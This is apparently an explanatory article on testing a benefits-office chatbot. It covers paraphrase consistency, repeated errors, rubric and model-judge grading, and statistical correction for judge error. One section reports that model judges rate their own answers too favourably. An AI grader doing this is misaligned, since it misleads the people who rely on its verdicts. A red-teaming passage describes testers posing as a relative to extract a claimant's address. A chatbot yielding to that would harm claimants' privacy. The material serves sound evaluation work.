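At the benefits office, a tester might paraphrase "How long do I have to appeal?" as "How long do I have to complain?" If complaints have a different time limit, the chatbot should give different answers. The tester could avoid some of these mistakes by having people or a language model check each paraphrase before using it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used language models for this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, and human reviewers agreed with the models' verdicts on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked.

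In some fields, mathematics can guarantee that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation as a rare case with an endless supply of such relations. Elsewhere, people mostly guess relations, extract them from existing material or collect them from volunteers, so a relation may be false.

### Are newer models more consistent?

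The models that Cho and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on logic puzzles. Their tool takes a puzzle in formal logic, applies a rule that can't change its meaning, and uses a language model to translate the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The models violated the relations in 21% to 29% of 3,091 tests.

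The researchers found only five false alarms among 360 violations. They may have missed some, because people checked only the 54 violations that GPT-5.4 had flagged for possible changes of meaning.

These results don't show that GPT-5.2 is less consistent than GPT-4, because the tests were different and often stranger than anything a user would type. One relation, for example, adds a false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one". Changes to the conclusion caused violations in 34% of tests, compared with 16% for changes such as reordering the premises.

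Ordinary paraphrases also change many answers, even when the overall score hardly changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on factual questions and mathematics. Paraphrasing typically changed accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing caused no detectable change in accuracy for four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue, but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

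Other systems are steadier. In *SecJev* (2026), models built for security decisions kept the same answer for 95% to 98% of paraphrased questions. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 performed about the same on code after changes that should not have affected the answer. A team can't assume that its own chatbot resembles either these systems or the less steady ones.

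Some of this instability could be ordinary variation between runs. To check, Faghih and colleagues asked four models the same questions repeatedly, sometimes in the same words and sometimes in different ones. On one set of questions, when Qwen-3 8B answered the same question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. New wordings caused more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. A test that only repeats one wording will therefore make most models look more reliable than they are.

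### Wrong every time

A chatbot that always says 90 days passes all three of the office's tests. It gives 90 days for both paraphrases and still gives 90 days after reading about the dog. For the two decision dates, it answers 2 May and 30 May, which are 28 days apart as required.

Two hypothetical chatbots are both 80% accurate. Chatbot A is right on 80% of questions, however they are worded, and always wrong on the rest. Chatbot B can answer any question but gets each one wrong for 20% of its wordings.

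| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked once | 80% | 80% |
| Right in one of two wordings but not the other | 0% | 32% |
| Right in all of five wordings | 80% | 33% |
| Right in at least one of five wordings | 80% | More than 99.9% |

A paraphrase test would find many errors in Chatbot B and none in Chatbot A, although someone who asks a question once is equally likely to get a wrong answer from either. Chatbot B may also be easier to improve. If it answered five wordings of each question and gave the most common answer, it would be right at least 94% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. With the same method, Chatbot A would still be right 80% of the time.

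The calculation for five wordings uses what Faghih and colleagues call a question's accessibility, *A*, the probability that the model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording. For *k* independently chosen wordings,

chance that all are right = *A*ᵏ

chance that at least one is right = 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ

A model's overall score is the average over all the questions. On a test of using software tools, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had almost the same average accessibility. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a question, but 6.8 points lower when one success was enough. The stricter score matters more for the benefits office, because a claimant who gets a plausible wrong date has no reason to ask again.

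Cho and colleagues measured how much their tests missed by comparing the results with the known answers to the source questions. In about 27% of tests the source answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% it was wrong and the relation failed. The tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers (27 of 37). They also found faults that checking the source answers against the known answers would have missed. In another 11% of tests the source answer was right but the relation failed, often because the follow-up answer was wrong.

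Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to find suspicious inputs, then having people work out the right answers. That saves labour, but even when the relation held, about a third of the source answers were wrong, so the office's caseworkers should also read some of the consistent replies.

A consistent error can be more dangerous than a random one because asking again doesn't reveal it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B changed its answer, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. They conclude that common methods for detecting hallucinations measure consistency rather than correctness.

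Better models may not remove the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats in every sample stay as common or become more common as models get larger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. On one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so users could still see fewer repeated errors overall.

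Checking an answer against another company's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

### CheckList, and tests with a known answer

An older method covers part of this gap by mixing relations with ordinary expected answers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, called it CheckList and designed it for the language programs of the time, most of which did a single task such as deciding whether a review was positive. It has three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes:

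- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. The chatbot must say "30 days" when someone asks how long they have to appeal.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer alone, as a paraphrase does.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should change the answer predictably, as a new decision date does.

Only the minimum functionality test would catch the chatbot that always says 90. An office that knows a few important answers should test them directly, even if it can't write an answer for every message.

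Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helped people find bugs. A team had already extensively tested its commercial program for judging the tone of texts, but found new bugs with CheckList. In another study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These results may not apply to a chatbot's paragraphs, because they come from 2020, when a typical output was a label that a program could compare exactly.

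Researchers have since extended metamorphic testing to agents, long conversations and chatbots that search documents, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies. Language models can now also suggest relations and write the test code. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tests whether changing a document's file format changes how a system interprets it. A system should find the same deadline in a claimant's decision letter whether the claimant uploads it as a PDF or a Word file.

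Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and check whether the failure rate rises. Tracking the rate makes false alarms less of a problem. If 12% of the office's paraphrase tests usually fail and 20% fail after an update, the update has probably made something worse, even if several of the paraphrases were always faulty. Finding the cause is harder, because a violation doesn't point to a line of code.

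### Checking a reply against a trusted document

When a fact is written down, the office can compare the chatbot's reply with the source. A person or program splits the reply into separate claims, looks for the passage that deals with each one, and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.

Suppose the chatbot replies, "You have 90 days to appeal, and you need a letter from your doctor," but the office's rules set a 30-day limit and don't mention a doctor's letter. The checker would mark the 90 days as contradicted and the letter as unsupported, even if the chatbot had given the same reply a thousand times. Ganesh and colleagues likewise recommend outside fact-checking, or more reliable training data, for errors that a model repeats.

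| Fault | Consistency tests | Check against the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot always says 90 days | Miss it | Catches it |
| It says 30 days in one wording and 90 in another | Catch it if they include both wordings | Catches it if it sees the wrong reply |
| It always leaves out the free adviser | Miss it | Misses it, unless the checker has a list of facts every reply must include |
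| It gives conflicting advice on something the rules don't cover | Catch it | Can't tell which advice is right |

A reply taken from an outdated leaflet will pass a check against that leaflet, so the office should check replies against the rules now in force. The checker can also misread a passage and accept a slightly wrong reply, such as "30 days from when the letter reaches you".

A chatbot that has access to the right document can still give inconsistent answers. Ganesh and colleagues found that a model's search may return different passages when the wording of the prompt changes. One claimant might get an answer from the current rules and another from an old page. Paraphrase tests can expose this fault.

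The two methods also work together on dates. The rules state the 30-day limit but don't list the last day to appeal for every decision. The office can check the limit against the rules, use a calendar to confirm the last day for one decision, and then use the date relation to test the chatbot's arithmetic for hundreds of others.

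## Who or what can judge open-ended answers, and how reliable is the judge?

The benefits office can use its rules to check whether a reply gives the right appeal period, but not whether the reply is good. A claimant writes, "You've refused me again and I can't face another form." A good reply would give the time limit, mention the free adviser and sound humane without promising that the appeal will succeed. To judge whether a reply does all that, the office can ask experts, ordinary users or another language model. It can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply, for any of them to apply.

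### What each judge can see, and what it costs

| Judge | What it can notice | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | A wrong rule, a serious omission, advice that would fail in practice | How the reply reads to someone new to the subject | High for every reply |
| Ordinary user | Whether the reply is clear, polite and useful | A confident error such as "90 days" | Low |
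| Written rubric | Whatever its authors thought to include | Everything else | High to write, low to reuse |
| Model judge | Much of what an expert would see, if it has the rule in front of it | Errors that it shares with the chatbot | Very low |

Expert judges cost far more than language models. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, each expert cost about $1.50 per answer, which is low for legal work. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for five current language models. At those rates, grading 5,000 of the office's replies would cost about $7,500 with one expert and between $2 and $36 with a model.

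### A rubric written by doctors

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with its own 30 yes-or-no criteria. The 141 physicians who built it wrote cases from their own practice or adapted real ones after removing identifying details. In a pilot, short rubrics missed important content and long ones included minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team settled on 30.

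Some criteria recur across many cases, such as whether the reply gives real information rather than just telling the patient to see a doctor. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case and may name a drug, dose or laboratory threshold. A second physician reviewed every case. The team then dropped cases that three leading models handled too well, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the rest.

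Writing each case took a physician 8 to 16 hours, and checking it took another 2 to 4. Building the whole benchmark cost roughly 1.6 million yuan, or about 640 yuan per case. For HealthBench, an older benchmark of the same kind, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

Zheng and colleagues had two groups of doctors independently apply the criteria to the same answers, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin-tossing. Agreement averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. The doctors disagreed most over answers that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital.

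A rubric can also require more than a good professional would write. When physicians answered 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that their answers met only 34% of the criteria, about 10 out of 30. Eleven leading models met 40% to 52% on the full benchmark, as scored by a model judge. These scores don't make the models better doctors, because a busy doctor leaves out much of what a rubric gives credit for.

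Every criterion in this benchmark counts the same, so omitting a drug interaction lowers the score by as much as omitting a disclaimer. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) avoids this in its law and finance rubrics by giving each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Somebody has to judge what the weights should be, but at least anyone can read them.

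### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge is a language model that receives a prompt and writes a verdict, as the grader in AA-Omniscience does. In the medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 judges one criterion at a time. It receives the case, the answer and the criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. If its output is unreadable, the criterion counts as not met. The benefits office could build its prompt the same way.

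| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the reply meets the criterion. Use only the rule supplied. |
| Rule | A claimant may appeal within 30 days of the date of the decision. |
| Criterion | The reply correctly states when the 30 days start. |
| Answer to be judged | You have 30 days from when the letter reaches you. |
| Verdict | Not met. The reply counts from the letter's arrival. |

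Other judges give a whole answer a score, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers.

The prompt needs the rule because, as Mughal and Bilal point out, "LLM as a judge" describes how somebody reached a verdict but gives no reason to trust it. A rubric seems to help a lot. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a model judge's scores and those of finance experts rose from 0.204 without the rubric to 0.627 with it. However, someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for scoring without the rubric, so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference.

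### Do model judges agree with people?

Percentage agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of the chatbot's replies are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with a caseworker 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1, or zero, for the judge that approves everything.

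Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time scored only about 0.48 on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The correction explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement on an even choice between two answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and if kappa includes those pairs, that would explain much of the remaining drop. A judge's rank also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on a harder set with objectively correct answers.

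A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other on the same task. Several recent studies report both. Akyürek and colleagues compared judges with lawyers and finance professionals. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) used financial analysts with about ten years' experience, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people look for rule violations in models' replies. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted replies by what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it.

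| Study | Judge and people (κ) | People with each other (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On these tasks, a good model judge agrees with a person about as well as a second person would. The choice of judge still matters, because the result in the first row holds for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.54.

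A judge can agree well with experts overall and still be consistently stricter or more lenient than they are. In the medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 matched the physicians nearly as well as they matched each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.759. But it marked only 37% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. A hospital could use such a judge to compare two chatbots, but would be wrong to report its 37% as the chatbot's score. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts, and it reached 0.826 on answers from models it had not seen in training. A team with enough expert labels may do better with a small specialised judge than with a large general one.

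### What sways a model judge

Early studies found that model judges favoured longer answers and whichever answer came first. Both biases have shrunk, at least in the leading models. Lukassen and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers, then swapped the order. Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is sent again, so they counted only the changes beyond that rate. By this measure, the swap changed at most 6% of verdicts for five models from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% for two models that served as judges in 2024.

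Cheap judges can still be strongly biased by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. It also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so a team that only repeated its tests would have thought it reliable. The remedy is to present each pair of answers in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

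Length can now count for or against an answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five 2026 models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues penalised padding, often heavily enough to reject the better answer when it was padded.

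An emotional tone and citations still change judges' verdicts. The citations in that study were invented, and some were implausible, so judges may have been right to distrust them. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Tone had a large effect on typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, but rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%.

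Models also favour their own answers when they act as judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because a model's own answer might be the best, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, and it persisted without the rubric.

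Strict yes-or-no criteria don't remove this bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. These errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. Most judges showed a much smaller bias on code, and some showed none. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The benefits office should at least avoid a judge from the same model family as its chatbot.

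### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the office knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total. The judge's flags come from two sources, bad replies that it catches and good replies that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = catch rate × failure rate + false-flag rate × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

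Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model judges. If the judge flags 80% of bad replies, 5% of good replies and 12% of all replies, the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%.

The same judge is much less useful when failures are rare. The share of its flags that are right is

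(catch rate × failure rate) ÷ flag rate

| True failure rate | Bad replies caught, per 10,000 replies | Good replies wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

If the true failure rate were 1%, six out of seven flags would be false alarms. An office that trusted the flags without checking them would report a failure rate of 5.75%.

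To estimate the two error rates, people have to grade some replies that the judge has also graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used the resulting error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

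*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in the measured rates. Suppose the office measured its 80% on 100 bad replies, its 5% on 200 good ones, and its 12% on 5,000 replies that only the judge has graded. The paper's formula gives a range of 4.7% to 13.0% for the failure rate. Having the judge grade a million more replies would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 good replies.

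If caseworkers graded 300 randomly chosen replies themselves and found 28 bad ones, they would estimate that 6.5% to 13.2% of replies are bad, a slightly narrower range. Lee and colleagues likewise found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

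Caseworkers can still use the judge to choose which replies to read. It would flag 600 of the 5,000 replies, and about 373 of those would be bad, compared with about 56 in a random sample of 600. But the flagged replies can't be used to measure the catch rate, because they include none of the bad replies the judge missed.

The correction also becomes unreliable if the judge is poor. With a catch rate of 30% and a false-flag rate of 20%, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and notes that using the same error rates for several models assumes the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Self-preference makes that assumption doubtful. If the office switched to a chatbot from the judge's own family and the catch rate fell from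 80% to 60%, a flag rate of 12% would mean a failure rate of 12.7% instead of 9.3%.

### What a skilled tester finds

An expert can notice a fault that nobody had thought to list, as OpenAI's testers partly did in April 2025. In one case from the medical benchmark, a cancer patient on immunotherapy may have developed lung inflammation as a side effect. All 11 models left out specialist tests and treatment steps that the case required. A general checklist would probably have missed this, because only someone who knew the drugs would think to ask for those steps. In *FrontierFinance*, expert graders disagreed about whether somebody else could check and maintain a financial model, but rarely about whether its numbers were correct. Comparing only the final figures would not have revealed problems with checking or maintaining the model.

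Adversarial testers try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The founder of the testing company Testlio argues in TechRadar's *Testing AI is not like testing software* that people with different backgrounds will try different attacks and so find failures that developers didn't expect. The article gives no data, and its author sells testing, but the reasoning is plausible. A person can read a reply, notice a weakness and test it further with attacks that nobody thought to include in a fixed test suite.

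Because testers adapt to each reply, their findings are also hard to repeat. A tester might pose as a claimant's sister, mention a hospital stay, get a sympathetic reply and, eight messages later, obtain the claimant's new address. The office can save the tester's messages and send them to the next version of the chatbot. But if the second reply differs, the third message no longer makes sense. The new version may pass the saved test and still give the address to someone who claims to be the claimant's brother.

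A better test gives testers a fixed goal and lets them choose how to reach it. The office could give ten people 20 minutes each to obtain another claimant's address, and record how many succeed. This takes more work than replaying a script, and the result depends on how skilled the ten people are. It also measures how easily a determined person can cause the failure, not how often ordinary claimants will encounter it. Some faults can be turned into ordinary tests once an expert has explained them, as the immunotherapy case was, but a physician can need two working days to write one hard case.

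### When the judges disagree about what is acceptable

Graders sometimes disagree because of errors, which more care would reduce, and sometimes because they have different standards. For example, the chatbot tells a disabled claimant, "Forms like this can be hard for people in your situation, so take your time." In an invented survey, 20% of non-disabled people and 70% of disabled people find this patronising.

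| Panel of 100 | Find it patronising | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 80 non-disabled, 20 disabled | 30 | Acceptable |
| 50 of each | 45 | Acceptable |
| 100 disabled | 70 | Patronising |

Each label is an accurate count of its panel's votes, but whoever chose the panel decided the result. If a data set stores only the word "acceptable", anyone who later tests a model against it can't see how the panel was chosen.

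Narayanan (2026) measured how much the choice of human raters can matter in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using ratings of writing quality instead of offensiveness. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. One model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer could truthfully describe this judge as fairly good or as useless, depending on which group's ratings they used for comparison.

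Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its agreement with the crowdworkers near zero. The experts' ratings were no better than the judge's at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings. The study can't determine whether the two panels differed because of the people or the procedure, since only the experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores. It also doesn't show that either panel was right.

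In practice, one product doesn't need everyone to agree. The benefits office can write a policy, such as one that bars the chatbot from commenting on a claimant's ability to complete a form unless the claimant raises it. Graders then decide whether the reply follows that rule, whatever they think of its tone. The reply about "people in your situation" fails unless the claimant had mentioned finding forms hard. Similarly, Mughal and Bilal count a lasting description of intended behaviour as a specification if others can inspect it, whoever wrote it, but treat a criterion that someone supplies for a single judgement as that person's opinion.

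This reply is largely right for testing, because a written rule gives the office a standard it can apply consistently and defend when a claimant complains. But graders can still disagree about what the rule covers. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two expert annotators used the same written codebook and reached a kappa of only 0.54 on its hardest distinction. The office would need to add examples of borderline replies and revise the rule when graders keep disagreeing about it.

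The office also still has to choose between the two groups' views when it writes the policy, and it could easily write one that suits its own staff. It should therefore consult disabled claimants before adopting the policy, and publish it so that they can object to a particular sentence, which they could not do with a majority label.
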